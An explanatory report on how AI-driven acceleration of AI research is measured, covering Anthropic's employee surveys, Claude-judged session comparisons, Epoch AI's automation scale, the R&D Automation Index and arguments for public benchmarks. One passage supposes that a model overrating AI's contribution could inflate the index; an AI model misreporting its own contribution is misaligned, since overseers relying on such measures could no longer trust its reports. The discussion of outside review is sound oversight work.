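Developers now rely more on measurements of their own work, and surveys are the easiest to run. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

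METR (2026) had strong doubts about an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites, so readers couldn't check much of the argument.

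Later self-reports are even higher. By autumn, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast. Both numbers could be right if something else, such as computing power, limits progress, but people probably also overestimate their own gains.

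Studies based on work logs don't rely on people's estimates, but someone still has to choose and judge the examples. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which an employee had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's or the employee's step was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On another 127 moments, where the employee had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would be ahead overall only if people chose badly in more than two-thirds of cases.

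A third approach is to list the work and rate how much of it AI does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring training runs. The idea comes from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. Each task gets a rating from 0 (AI is not used) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. When a benchmark score rises, the list helps show which parts of the job the gain covers. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and notes that future AI systems may not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues.

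Anthropic used this scale to build its R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. One instance of Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and another rated the AI's part in it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

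The steep rise partly reflects the cutoff for counting a task as led by AI, which is level 4. Suppose a company rates 100 tasks at level 3, and 26 of them later move up to level 4. The average rating rises from 3 to 3.26, but the share that AI leads jumps from zero to 26%. The share also can't be converted into a research speed. If that 26% of the work no longer took any human time and the rest were unchanged, research would go 1.35 times as fast, but Claude also helps with most of the rest. A model that overrates AI's contribution could also inflate the index, whether or not a second copy of it does the rating.

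### Evidence that outsiders can compare

Toner and colleagues concluded that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure, understand or forecast the automation of AI research. They want companies to collect and share more internal indicators, since the public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to release. But they think more data may not settle the argument, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

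There is still a good case for benchmarks, because they are the only public evidence that lets outsiders compare developers directly. An outside group can run two companies' public models on the same tasks with the same harness. By contrast, Anthropic's index and OpenAI's success rates use different definitions, and nobody outside can rerun either of them. Even METR's detailed assessment is hard to check, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. Even METR's reviewers, who had unusual access, needed benchmark scores to calculate their figure of 1.9.

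That dependence is also a weakness. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so models could be improving twice as fast on those tasks and more slowly on everything else. Outsiders can also test only the models they have access to. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, but the scores of unreleased models ruled this out. Public benchmarks are still useful for comparing released models, but to find out whether a developer has crossed its own threshold, reviewers need to see the unreleased models and publish more of what they find.
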